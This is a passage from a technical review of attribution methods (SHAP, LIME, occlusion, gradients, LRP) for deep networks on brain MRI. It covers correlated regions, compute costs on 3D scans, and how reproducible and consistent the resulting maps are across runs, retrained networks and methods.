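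The coloured brain maps from this study therefore explain the forest. A region scores highly if its intensity helps the forest predict the autoencoder's error, even if the autoencoder doesn't depend on that region more than on others. The forests also had little data, with 116 regions as inputs and only 188 people in the Alzheimer's group. For healthy people in the comparison with Alzheimer's patients, the highest scores were in the right lingual gyrus, which helps process vision, and the right supplementary motor area. Neither is a typical site of early Alzheimer's disease, but they needn't be, because the forest doesn't predict the diagnosis. Gorriz and colleagues warn against trusting attractive maps without statistical checks.

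### Networks compared with classical models

Bloch and Friedrich (2024) used SHAP and LIME to explain both classical models and 3D networks in *Systematic comparison of 3D Deep learning and classical machine learning explanations*, and also applied Grad-CAM and a related method to the networks. According to their presentation *Machine learning and interpretability methods to investigate Alzheimer's disease* (2024), the training archive had 512 healthy people and 335 Alzheimer's patients, and two other archives, with 517 and 902 people, served as external tests. The classical models used regional volumes adjusted for head size, and the networks used whole skull-stripped scans.

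The networks did no better than the classical models, and they generalised worse to one of the external archives. According to the explanations, the classical models relied on the inferior and middle temporal gyri, the hippocampus and the amygdala, all of which earlier research had linked to the disease. The networks relied on a wider range of regions, including the entorhinal cortex but also the optic chiasm (where the optic nerves cross), blood vessels and the fourth ventricle.

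Bloch and Friedrich suggest that the networks may use texture, which a table of volumes doesn't contain. The presentation also lists as an open question whether the networks overfitted. The summary by region may also have exaggerated very small structures, since a few noisy voxels can dominate the average of a region as small as the optic chiasm. Only the first explanation would mean that the networks had found something new about the disease.

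The comparison also included voxel-based morphometry, a standard statistical method that finds where tissue differs between patients and healthy people. Both sets of explanations were reasonably similar to its results, and the classical models' explanations were slightly closer. This similarity measures plausibility, so an accurate explanation of a network that used the blood vessels would score worse than a wrong one that pointed to the hippocampus.

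### Correlated regions

Brain regions shrink together with age and disease, so the other regions carry information about a missing one. The Shapley formula does not specify what should replace the missing region in that case.

Interventional Shapley values replace a removed region with data drawn from the whole population, regardless of the rest of the scan. Conditional Shapley values use data from people whose remaining regions resemble the patient's. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, but then assume independent inputs to make the calculation practical, which turns it into the interventional version. Much of the confusion comes from this step, because the usual software computes something different from the definition.

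Suppose a table contains the volumes of the hippocampus (h) and the amygdala (a), scaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A patient has −2 for both. Three models predict the same risk score of 2 for this patient, but they use different inputs:

| Risk score | Interventional: h | Interventional: a | Conditional: h | Conditional: a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
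| −h | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| −a | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| −(h + a)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, when only the amygdala is known, the conditional version gives an expected hippocampal volume of 0.9 × −2 = −1.8, so the expected risk is 1.8. Adding the amygdala first therefore contributes 1.8 and adding it second contributes nothing, so its average contribution is 0.9. This is almost half of the credit, even though the model does not use the amygdala.

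Supporters of interventional values consider this a serious error, because an explanation of a model should give zero to an input the model ignores. The table supports this view when the aim is to check a model, since the three models use different anatomy and only the interventional scores show that clearly.

Supporters of conditional values object that the interventional version tests the model on unrealistic combinations of brain regions, such as the patient's small hippocampus with the large amygdala of a random healthy person. The training data may never have contained such a pairing, so a flexible model can respond to it arbitrarily, and that response would affect the scores. Conditional values avoid such combinations and describe which regions carry information about the prediction, which suits a search for signs of disease. But they require estimating how every set of regions depends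 on every other set, and errors in that estimate also affect the scores.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2025 review, warns that SHAP's assumption of independent inputs can assign importance wrongly when variables are correlated. Whether an attribution is wrong depends on whether it is meant to explain the model or the disease. A value of zero for the amygdala correctly describes the model −h but is misleading about Alzheimer's disease. Gorriz and colleagues note the same risk, that SHAP can discard regions that share variance with others.

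For a whole scan, copying tissue from a random person gives interventional values, while generating tissue that fits the rest of the patient's brain gives conditional ones, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee favoured. The interventional version is better for finding out what a particular network uses, preferably with references matched for age and sex to limit impossible brains. Matching moves it slightly towards the conditional version, but a region that the network ignores still scores zero.

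Bloch and Friedrich avoid part of the problem by merging highly correlated measurements into groups, which they call aspects, and scoring each group as one input. In the example, the hippocampus and amygdala together would score 2 under both definitions for all three models. But the score no longer shows which of the two the model used. Groups are also harder to interpret. In the presentation, one patient's chart attributes the prediction to "aspect 27" and "aspect 24", which mean nothing without a list of their contents.

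Merging also can't remove correlations that run through the whole brain. To get measurements that each reflected only one region, Siegel and colleagues had to subtract between 15 and 425 components of shared variation, depending on the type of measurement. Cortical thickness and surface area needed the most. Groups small enough to identify individual structures will still share much of this variation, so the choice between conditional and interventional values still affects the scores.

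## What the methods cost on three-dimensional scans

Occlusion, LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP run the network once for every altered copy of a scan, so their computing time depends on the number of copies. A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and SmoothGrad at a common setting takes 20 of each.

### Counting the passes

Rieke and colleagues occluded scans of 193 × 229 × 193 voxels with a cube 40 voxels wide. The cube has 154 possible positions along each 193-voxel axis and 190 along the 229-voxel axis, so moving it one voxel at a time takes 154 × 190 × 154 = 4,506,040 forward passes. A stride of 10 voxels reduces this to 16 × 19 × 16 = 4,864, and a stride of 20 to 8 × 10 × 8 = 640. Occluding 100 atlas regions one at a time takes 100 passes, plus one for the intact scan.

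Computing exact Shapley values for 100 regions would take 2¹⁰⁰ forward passes through the network, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Permutation sampling takes about 100 passes for each random ordering of the regions, so 50 orderings take about 5,000.

To turn these counts into time, suppose that a forward pass takes 50 milliseconds and a backward pass 100. These assumed times fit the training times of Siegel and colleagues, who trained 18-layer networks on scans of 182 × 218 × 182 voxels, using graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB of memory. Training took about two days for 150,000 updates with eight scans each, or 0.14 seconds per scan for both passes and the update. The last column of the table covers 4,576 scans, the size of their test set, which was 10 per cent of their 45,760 participants.

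| Method | Passes per scan | Time per scan | Time for 4,576 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.15 seconds | 11 minutes |
| SmoothGrad, 20 noisy copies | 20 forward, 20 backward | 3 seconds | 3.8 hours |
| Occlusion, 100 atlas regions | 101 forward | 5 seconds | 6.4 hours |
| DeepSHAP, 100 references | about 100 forward, 100 backward | 15 seconds | 19 hours |
| Occlusion, 40-voxel cube, stride 20 | 641 forward | 32 seconds | 1.7 days |
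| LIME, 1,000 copies | 1,000 forward | 50 seconds | 2.6 days |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 copies | 2,000 forward | 100 seconds | 5.3 days |
| Occlusion, 40-voxel cube, stride 10 | 4,865 forward | 4 minutes | 13 days |
| Permutation sampling, 50 orders of 100 regions | about 5,000 forward | 4 minutes | 13 days |
| Occlusion, 40-voxel cube, stride 1 | 4,506,041 forward | 2.6 days | 33 years |
| Exact Shapley values, 100 regions | 1.3 × 10³⁰ forward | 2 × 10²¹ years | 9 × 10²⁴ years |

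Occluding atlas regions takes less than twice as much computation as SmoothGrad. Perturbation becomes computationally heavy when it uses small patches, short strides or the many combinations that Shapley values require.

Fifty orders may also be too few. If the amount a region adds has a standard deviation of 0.05 across orders, its average over 50 orders has a standard error of 0.007. If 100 regions share a change in probability of 0.6, regions score only 0.006 on average, so most scores couldn't be reliably distinguished from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take 2,500 orders, or about 3.5 hours per scan.

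Four minutes per scan is rarely a problem for one patient, but it is for a benchmark. Siegel and colleagues tested ten anatomical measures with a separate network for each. Running 50 orders for every test scan and network would take 132 days on one GPU, compared with 38 hours for SmoothGrad. They say that computing time limited the range of architectures, scan types and measures in their study, but they don't give it as the reason for leaving out perturbation methods. A random sample of the test scans would have made these methods practical, since 5,000 passes for each of 200 scans take 14 hours per network.

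### Memory and batching

A backward pass needs the feature maps from the forward pass, so the GPU has to keep them all in memory. Perturbation methods don't need derivatives, so the GPU can discard each layer's feature maps once the next layer has used them. In the network of Rieke and colleagues, the first layer has eight filters, and its feature maps take up 273 MB per scan at full resolution and four bytes per value. With 64 filters, that layer alone would need 2.2 GB.

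Memory limits how many scans or copies the GPU can process in one batch. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) compared several methods on large two-dimensional images and found that memory constrained DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP the most.

The model processes each altered copy independently, so a program can run the copies in batches or divide them among several GPUs. Eight GPUs would cut the 13 days in the table to 1.7. Batching on a single GPU helps less with three-dimensional scans than with small images, because one scan may already use the GPU fully. Making the copies on the GPU as needed also avoids having to store them, since 5,000 copies of a single scan with 8.5 million voxels would take about 170 GB.

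### Coarser units and better-chosen copies

The simplest way to reduce computation is to remove larger pieces of the scan. Yang and colleagues calculated that covering the neighbourhood of every voxel in a scan of 110 × 110 × 110 voxels requires more than a million passes, which could take hours on a GPU. Covering segments instead reduces the number of passes by three to four orders of magnitude, but all the tissue in a segment then receives the same score. If an atlas region contains both a decisive patch of cortex and a lot of irrelevant tissue, its score doesn't show where the patch lies.

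If the brain is divided into few enough regions, sampling is unnecessary. Ten regions have 1,024 combinations, which take 51 seconds to evaluate at 50 milliseconds each. The result is exact for that division of the brain and that replacement value.

Other estimators are designed to get more information from each copy. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses a regression, as KernelSHAP does, but adds terms for combinations of regions that act together. With 10,000 copies and about 1,000 such terms, its squared error was 6 to 62 times smaller than that of a similar regression without them. The fit takes longer, but this matters little when the network is slow to run.

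*ShaplEIG* (2026) instead presents a method that calculates which combination of parts would be most informative to run next. With up to 100 parts, this calculation takes minutes to hours at every step. A network that takes 50 milliseconds per pass could run 1,200 more copies in one minute, so the method only makes sense for much slower models.

### Hierarchical splitting

Owen values reduce the number of combinations by first dividing the regions into groups. To score the left hippocampus, the method tries all combinations of the regions in its own group, but keeps or removes each of the other groups as a whole. Scoring 100 regions in ten groups of ten takes about 5.2 million model outputs instead of 10³⁰. That is still too many, so software also samples the combinations or splits the groups into smaller ones over several levels. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) describes this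 as SHAP's way of trading accuracy for speed on images.

The scores then depend on the grouping, much as they change when an atlas merges regions. In the earlier example, where any one of three regions is enough for a diagnosis, grouping two of them gives those two 1/4 each and the third 1/2, although the network treats all three identically. A tree based on anatomy is easier to defend than one based on equal cuts through the image, but it also affects the scores.

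Teneggi and colleagues go further and search only the parts of the image that matter:

1. Cut the image into four quadrants and run the network on all 16 combinations of them.
2. Calculate the exact Shapley value of each quadrant.
3. Discard the quadrants with a score of zero, or below a chosen threshold.
4. Cut each remaining quadrant into four, with everything outside it replaced, and repeat until the pieces reach a chosen minimum size.

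If the search cuts each piece into γ parts and ends with k relevant pieces out of n, it needs at most 2^γ · k · log_γ(n) model outputs. Halving all three axes of a scan at once gives eight parts and 256 combinations at each step. Suppose a scan of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels contains one relevant cube 8 voxels wide, out of 4,096 such cubes. Four levels of eight-way cuts find it with 1,024 outputs, while halving one axis at a time takes 12 levels but only 48 outputs. Navaratnarajah and colleagues cut their stroke scans into four boxes instead of eight to reduce the number of outputs needed. They still describe the amount of computation as a significant limitation and suggest running the altered copies in batches.

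Teneggi and colleagues tested their method on synthetic images, malaria-infected blood smears and traffic scenes, where they knew which pixels were relevant. On a Quadro RTX 5000 GPU, it was one to two orders of magnitude faster than the other Shapley-based methods and located the relevant objects more accurately. Only Grad-CAM was faster, and its maps were less accurate.

These gains depend on the assumption that the output is positive as soon as any relevant part is visible. This is reasonable for an infected cell in a blood smear, and perhaps for a small tumour. The assumption fails if a diagnosis requires atrophy in both hippocampi. The search would first give each half of the brain a score of 1/2. It would then test the left half with the right half replaced. Nothing there would produce the diagnosis, so the search would stop without marking either hippocampus.

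The assumption also fails when the pieces are too small. In the malaria images, patches of 5 × 5 pixels didn't show enough of a cell for the network to recognise it, and the map broke down. Under the assumption, all relevant pieces are equally important, so they all get the same score in the final map. The method is a poor choice for widespread atrophy, where many regions each add a little evidence.

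### Combinations of connected regions

Li, Dvornek and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Interpretation of Deep Learning Models Using Graph Structure*, reduced the number of combinations by assuming that brain regions with weakly related activity don't act together in the network. They studied functional MRI scans of 82 children with autism and 48 healthy children of similar age and IQ, recorded while the children watched biological motion. They divided the brain into 116 atlas regions.

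They correlated the average signals of each pair of regions over time, averaged the correlation over the patients in the training data, and counted the pair as connected if the result was above the mean. They then calculated Shapley values in two ways. The centralised version combines a region only with its direct neighbours in this graph. The hierarchical version divides the graph into ten communities of closely connected regions and combines regions only within a community. A community of 12 regions has 4,096 possible combinations, while all 116 regions have about 10³⁵.

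Large neighbourhoods still have too many combinations, so Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 random orders for them. They replaced the removed regions with data from a random training scan and scored the change in the logarithm of the predicted probability. They divided each region's score by its number of voxels so that large regions wouldn't dominate.

Li and colleagues reduced each brain volume to 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, each holding the mean and standard deviation of the signal over three consecutive time points. The network's accuracy was 85.7 per cent. On one GTX 1080 Ti GPU, explaining its output for the seven test subjects with autism took 21,000 seconds (50 minutes per person) with the centralised version and 26,000 seconds (62 minutes per person) with the hierarchical one. The scans that Rieke and colleagues used have 260 times as many voxels. If the time grew in proportion, the centralised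 version would take about nine days per person on the same GPU.

To test the scores, Li and colleagues corrupted the regions that together accounted for half of each method's total positive score. They compared the results with scores from removing one region at a time.

| Method | Fall in predicted probability | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised Shapley values | 0.720 | 0.714 |
| Hierarchical Shapley values | 0.693 | 0.714 |
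| One region at a time | 0.335 | 0.428 |

On an image of a handwritten 8, corrupting the areas that held 90 per cent of the positive score lowered the probability by 0.89 and 0.91 for the two Shapley versions and by 0.20 for single regions.

The comparison favours the Shapley versions because it fixes the share of the score removed, not the amount of tissue. Li and colleagues observe that Shapley scores for the digit were smoother and more widely distributed. Half of a widely distributed score can cover more of the brain, and corrupting a larger area would lower the prediction further even if the ranking were no better. The accuracy figures are also based on very few people, corresponding to five and three out of seven.

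The two versions shared 19 of their 20 highest-scoring regions, but the rank correlation over all regions was only 0.58. Li and colleagues also explained a random forest trained on the connections between regions, and seven of its ten most important regions by a standard measure were among the top ten of both Shapley versions. None of these tests compares the shortcuts with Shapley values over all 116 regions, so the size of the approximation error is unknown.

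Li and colleagues proved that the centralised version is exact if a region is independent of everything outside its neighbourhood, given any of its neighbours, whether or not the diagnosis is also known. The hierarchical version requires the communities to be independent of each other. Brain data don't meet these conditions exactly, and a cut-off at the mean correlation treats regions just below it as unconnected. The problem is probably worse in structural scans, because atrophy and head size affect the whole brain. These shortcuts could also miss a rule that depends on two barely correlated regions, because the conditions mostly concern the data rather than how the network combines regions.

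### Networks that predict Shapley values

Another approach moves the cost from explaining each scan to training. *FastSHAP* (2021) introduced a second network, the explainer, which takes an image and outputs estimates of all its Shapley values in one forward pass. Training needs no correct Shapley values:

1. Choose a training scan and a random set of regions to keep, and run the classifier on the masked copy.
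2. Run the explainer on the intact scan, and add up its scores for the regions in the set.
3. Compare the sum with the change in the classifier's output between the fully masked scan and the partly masked copy.
4. Adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the squared difference, with sets drawn or weighted as in KernelSHAP.

Once trained, the explainer is orders of magnitude faster than sampling, but training it could take a lot of computing time. If training made ten rounds through 36,608 scans, 80 per cent of the participants in Siegel and colleagues' study, with 32 masked copies per scan in each round, the classifier alone would need 11.7 million passes, or 6.8 days at 50 milliseconds each. That is about half the time needed to sample 50 orders for all 4,576 test scans, and the explainer then needs only one pass for each further scan.

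Changing the classifier, atlas or replacement value means retraining the explainer. It can also be wrong without any visible sign, most likely for patients whose scans differ from the training data. Comparing it with a long sampling run on some of these scans would be a sensible check.

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) combines the two networks into one. The model calculates a score for each part of the input and adds the scores up to make its prediction, so the explanation needs no extra computation. The model's scores were considerably more accurate than FastSHAP's on both tables and images, and on tables its predictions were about as good as those of leading methods. But it replaces the classifier, so it can't explain an existing one.

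### Measured run times

Few published studies report how long it takes to explain the output of a three-dimensional brain network. Navaratnarajah and colleagues (2025) and Siegel and colleagues (2025) both describe the computation required as a limitation, but neither study gives timings.

The most detailed recent timings come from CT. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* applied KernelSHAP to a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in whole-body scans of about 237 × 512 × 512 voxels. The network processes each scan as many overlapping blocks. The program stored the outputs for the intact scan and recalculated only the blocks that contained altered voxels. It also processed only the part of the scan that could affect a region chosen by the user. The timings are averages over eight scans, and the paper doesn't name the GPU.

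| Units removed | Copies | Blocks reused | Time per copy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organs, about 9 | 1,000 | 32% | 3.58 seconds | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Supervoxels cut along organ borders, several hundred | 2,000 | 30% | 3.57 seconds | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| Regular supervoxels, several hundred | 2,000 | 15% | 4.41 seconds | 2 hours 32 minutes |

To check convergence, the number of copies was increased until the scores stabilised and the linear model predicted the outputs for new copies well. Sampling was unnecessary for whole organs, because nine organs have only 512 combinations and computing exact values would have taken about half an hour.

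At 3.6 seconds per copy, the brain study would take 2.6 years instead of 13 days. A whole-brain classifier is usually faster because it processes the scan in one piece. But it benefits less from stored results, since its output depends on the whole scan and a typical KernelSHAP copy changes regions all over the brain.

Gradient methods are also faster than perturbation methods on two-dimensional images, though the gap is smaller. *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024) reports 0.29 seconds per mammogram for Grad-CAM and 50.5 seconds for LIME. In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of prostate tissue slides, occlusion took 1.06 seconds for each small tile but almost 27 minutes for a whole slide, and used about 36 GB of GPU memory. The memory use probably reflects the batch size, because a forward pass alone needs little memory.

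Generating replacement tissue can take longer than running the network. Geiger and colleagues needed up to about 2.5 seconds on an L40S GPU to generate one healthy version of a two-dimensional medical image. Generating one healthy version per scan and copying regions from it into every altered copy adds almost nothing to the total time. Conditional Shapley values need tissue that fits whichever regions remain, so each of the 5,000 copies would require its own image. At 2.5 seconds each, that adds about 3.5 hours per scan, compared with four minutes for the classifier, and generating three-dimensional tissue would take longer.

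The acceptable delay depends on the use. Blake and colleagues point out that every second of waiting during an operation could prolong it, whereas screening results can take hours, days or weeks.

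## Whether maps repeat and agree

Two attribution maps of the same scan can differ for three reasons:

- Variation between runs: a method draws random numbers, so it gives different scores when it explains the same network twice. LIME draws random masks, permutation sampling draws random orders and SmoothGrad draws random noise.
- Variation between retrained copies: networks with the same design and about the same accuracy produce different maps, because training starts from random weights and presents the scans in a random order.
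- Variation between methods: two methods give different scores for the same scan and the same network.

Variation between runs shows how precisely a method has estimated its own score, but not whether that score is right. The plain gradient, LRP and occlusion with a fixed replacement value use no random numbers, so they repeat exactly. In the earlier example of a black patch in a healthy brain, occlusion raises the probability of disease from 0.12 to 0.95 on every run, so every run gives the same misleading map.

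Maps can vary between retrained copies of a network because of the method or because the copies themselves differ. If two copies use different regions, faithful maps of them should not match. A program that ignored the network and always highlighted the hippocampus would pass any stability test. Guided backpropagation comes close to this, because its maps barely depend on the weights of the network's higher layers.

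Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since a derivative and a removal measure different things. Disagreement clearly indicates an error only when both methods estimate the same quantity. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, for example, should agree if they use the same regions and the same replacement values.

### Ten copies of one Alzheimer's network

Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, trained one network design ten times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the scans. They used the same 969 scans as Rieke and colleagues and again kept 30 patients and 30 healthy people for testing. Balanced accuracy averaged 86.7 per cent and ranged from 83.1 to 90.1.

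They explained every test scan with gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion by a cube of zeros. For each of the ten networks, they averaged the maps of the patients it had classified correctly and scaled the average by its highest score. Only some of the guided backpropagation averages highlighted the hippocampus, and in a few, a large share of the score was in the cerebellum.

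Eitel and Ritter then compared the ten averages in two ways. The first was the distance between two maps, which is the square root of the summed squared differences over all voxels. The second was the overlap, which is the share of the ten highest-scoring atlas regions that two runs have in common. They ranked the regions by total score, by average score per voxel, and by the ratio of the patients' total to the healthy group's total.

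| Method | Distance, patients | Distance, healthy people | Overlap by total | Overlap by average per voxel | Overlap by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3,102 | 3,145 | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,930 | 1,992 | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| LRP | 2,241 | 2,196 | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 25,553 | 30,774 | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |

Eitel and Ritter concluded that LRP and guided backpropagation were the most consistent methods. Occlusion's distances were 8 to 15 times those of the other three. They thought this might be because its maps are coarse.

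The arithmetic supports this explanation. If one map has a score of 1 and the other 0 at a single voxel, and they match everywhere else, the Euclidean distance between them is 1. If they differ by the same amount throughout a cube 20 voxels wide, or 8,000 voxels, the distance is √8,000, about 89. Speckled gradient maps also have a few very bright voxels, so scaling by the maximum leaves most of the others near zero. Two such maps can be close by this measure even if their bright voxels are in different places.

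Regional overlap depends much less on sharpness, and on that measure occlusion did better than gradient times input in all three rankings but worse than LRP and guided backpropagation. The patch therefore probably explains most of the distance but not all of the variation. Blurring the gradient maps to the width of the patch before measuring the distance would have made the comparison fairer. The patch may also have been a poor choice, since Munroe and colleagues considered this study's occlusion map uninterpretable because of its large window.

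Overlap by total score makes every method look more repeatable than it is, because the largest regions, such as the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum, collected the most score. A map of pure noise, equally strong everywhere, would also rank the regions by size and could reach 100 per cent overlap. The average score per voxel is more informative, and by that measure about one region in ten changed between runs even for LRP.

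The study also can't separate the effects of the methods from those of the networks, as Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object in their 2022 review. Its ranking assumes that all ten networks relied on the same regions. If they didn't, the most stable method may be the least faithful one. A method that barely responds to the weights would be expected to score high, as guided backpropagation did. The networks also differed in accuracy by up to seven percentage points. Each network's average included only the patients it had classified correctly, so the ten averages partly describe different people.

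### Restoring grey matter in retrained networks

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues had already tested the method and the network separately in their study of learned masks that restore grey matter. They first compared masks for a fixed network, then retrained it.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues used two measures. First, they added up how strongly each mask altered each of 120 atlas regions and calculated the cosine similarity between the totals for two masks, which is 1 if the masks have the same regional pattern and 0 if they share no region. Second, they applied a mask to scans or networks for which they hadn't optimised it and recorded the network's predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease, which is low if the mask still works.

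| What differs between the two masks | Regional similarity | Probability of disease with the other mask |
|---|---|---|
| Two scans of one patient, same network | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Patient groups from two archives, same network | 0.89 to 0.99 | below 0.001 |
| Two patients, same network | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Network retrained on the same scans | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Network retrained on a different split of the scans | 0.65 | 0.78 |

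Retraining the model changed the masks more than switching to another patient did. Reusing the same training scans hardly reduced this change, so the starting weights and the course of training mattered more than the choice of scans.

Accuracy did not reveal this. The five networks trained on different splits had balanced accuracies of 0.86 to 0.90 on the test set and 0.85 to 0.92 on a second archive. The study doesn't report accuracies for the networks retrained on the same scans, but according to the later review, performance didn't change.

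The comparison between patients is not quite like with like, because the masks for single scans used penalties 100 times stronger than those for the group masks. The second row of the table is a better comparison because it uses only group masks. With a fixed network, these masks had a similarity of at least 0.89 even when the patients came from another archive, compared with 0.69 after retraining. The search for the smallest mask may still exaggerate how much retraining changes the masks. If two networks rely almost equally on the hippocampus and the amygdala, a slight difference in that balance could determine which region the mask covers most strongly.

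The five masks from the different splits agreed in part. The hippocampus and parahippocampal gyrus were among the five most altered regions in all five masks, the fusiform gyrus in four and the amygdala in three. The putamen, pallidum and thalamus each appeared in only one, so a researcher who had trained a single network could easily have reported the putamen as a finding.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suggest training on more scans and starting from better weights, for example those of a network that has first learned to reconstruct scans. Research outside brain imaging suggests that the problem varies widely:

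- *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studied networks that predict how authentic people judge images to be. Across ten copies of each design, LIME maps had an average correlation of about 0.85.
- *Signal or noise?*, a paper on heart recordings, found average correlations between retrained networks of 0.82 for SmoothGrad and 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation.

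Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, looked for the source of such differences. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but work differently. The researchers trained groups of 100 networks on tabular data and small photographs, and varied only the starting weights, only the order of the data, or only the dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They compared maps only where two networks gave the same answer for the same input, which avoids the problem with Eitel and Ritter's averages.

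On tabular data, maps generally agreed least when the starting weights changed. On photographs, the three sources of variation differed less in their effect. Having more equally accurate networks didn't necessarily lower agreement, so agreement has to be measured by comparing the maps themselves. Apicella and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations became more consistent as the training data grew. If that holds for brain scans, explanations from networks trained on a few hundred people should be among the least consistent.

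### LIME and SHAP for brain age

Lombardi, Diacono and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Personalized Age Prediction With Brain Morphology*, compared LIME with SHAP on a table of measurements instead of whole scans. Software extracted 1,213 measurements, such as the thickness, curvature and volume of brain regions, from the scans of 378 healthy males aged 6 to 48, collected at 17 sites.

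The procedure had four steps:

1. Hold out all the people from one site.
2. Draw a random 80 per cent of the remaining people and train a network to predict age. Repeat this 100 times.
3. Explain the prediction for each held-out person with LIME and with SHAP for each of the 100 networks.
4. Correlate the scores from every pair of networks, which gives 4,950 correlations per person and method. Lombardi and colleagues call this the intra-consistency.

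The networks' predicted ages had a mean error of 2.7 years and a correlation of 0.86 with actual age. At every site, intra-consistency was above 0.5 for SHAP and below 0.4 for LIME. It did not depend significantly on a person's age, IQ or scan quality for either method.

Lombardi and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more reliable than LIME. They also report that grouping people by the similarity of their SHAP scores produced groups of clearly different ages, while LIME scores did not. This grouping result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person's SHAP scores add up to the difference between their predicted age and the average prediction. Older people therefore tend to have more positive scores and younger people more negative ones, so SHAP scores would separate people by age to some extent even if SHAP divided that difference badly among the input features.

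The intra-consistency also combines variation between networks with variation between runs of the method, since the two score lists in each pair differed in both. LIME has to estimate a coefficient for each of the 1,213 measurements, so much of its inconsistency could be sampling error. Running each method twice on the same network would have shown how much.

### What more samples can fix

Sampling error in LIME comes from the random choice of masked copies, and it falls with the square root of their number. If LIME keeps each superpixel in half of the copies, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

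2s/√n,

where n is the number of copies and s is the typical distance between the network's outputs and the linear model's predictions. With s = 0.1 and the default 1,000 copies, the standard error is 0.006. That is as large as the average score in the earlier example of 100 regions sharing a change of 0.6, so the ranking of all but the strongest would be mostly chance. Four times as many copies would halve the error. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling improve at the same rate, as does SmoothGrad with more noisy copies.

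LIME's scores depend on the replacement value, the borders of the superpixels, the weighting of the copies and the assumption of a linear model, however many copies the program makes. Even with unlimited copies, LIME's coefficients couldn't distinguish the two rules for the hippocampi.

SHAP maps depend partly on whose scans are used as the reference. With ten reference people, sampling more feature orders makes the result more precise for those ten, but only adding more people reduces the effect of which people were chosen.

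Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, makes a map repeat exactly. The error from random sampling remains, but the user can no longer see it by comparing repeated runs.

More copies also can't reduce the variation between retrained networks. If a region's score has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs and 0.05 between retrained networks, the combined standard deviation is √(0.01² + 0.05²), or 0.051. Making ten times as many copies lowers it only to 0.050 and takes ten times the computing time. Averaging over ten retrained networks lowers it to 0.016. But that average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and a doctor who wants to know why the installed network made a particular diagnosis needs that network's map.

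### When two methods disagree

Lombardi and colleagues also averaged each person's scores over the 100 networks. The correlation between the averaged SHAP and LIME scores was only 0.52.

Random variation can hardly explain why the average LIME and SHAP maps differ. If the scores from single networks have an average correlation of r and their deviations are independent, the averages over two separate sets of k networks have a correlation of k·r/(1 + (k − 1)·r). This is 0.98 for LIME, with r = 0.3 and k = 100, and higher still for SHAP. Since both averages are very repeatable, their disagreement must be systematic. One likely cause is that LIME weights its altered copies of the image by a rule of thumb, while SHAP derives its weights from the Shapley formula.

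The difference between SHAP and LIME would change a study's anatomical conclusions. For each method, Lombardi and colleagues listed the 25 measurements whose scores changed most consistently with age. The SHAP list is mostly cortical thickness, folding and curvature, while the LIME list is mostly white-matter and deeper structures. The only measurement on both lists is the curvature of the right precentral gyrus.

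Methods disagree on whole images too. Rieke and colleagues found that occlusion by region gave different maps from their other three methods, and Siegel and colleagues obtained conflicting maps for multiple sclerosis. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* compared methods on functional MRI scans of people looking at faces. Most methods highlighted the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation also highlighted other areas that a conventional statistical analysis had linked to the task, but LRP-type methods and methods that use a reference image did not.

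Agreement between methods is also easy to over-interpret. Dyrba and colleagues report that all the methods except Grad-CAM gave visually similar maps in their earlier comparison on Alzheimer's scans. Many backward methods share most of their calculation, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. In a ReLU network, for example, LRP with the ε-rule is the same as gradient times input. Eitel and Ritter found a large gap between these two methods, which suggests that they used a different LRP rule. Agreement between a gradient map and occlusion is more informative because the two methods calculate their scores differently, although both give each hippocampus a score of zero when either one alone is enough for the diagnosis.

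## Tests in which the correct brain region is known

An attribution map can highlight the hippocampus of an Alzheimer's patient, as expected, even if the network didn't use the hippocampus. The network may have relied on the outline left by skull removal, and the method may have highlighted the hippocampus for an unrelated reason, such as its contrast with the fluid around it. A map that looks wrong is also ambiguous, because high scores along the edge of the brain could be an error of the method or could correctly show that the network relied on a shortcut.

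Many studies still judge maps by their appearance. Ahad and colleagues, for example, define a correct explanation as one that highlights tumour regions consistent with expert knowledge. By this definition, a map that accurately showed a network relying on a scanner artefact would be incorrect, and the output of an edge detector would be correct if it happened to trace the tumour.

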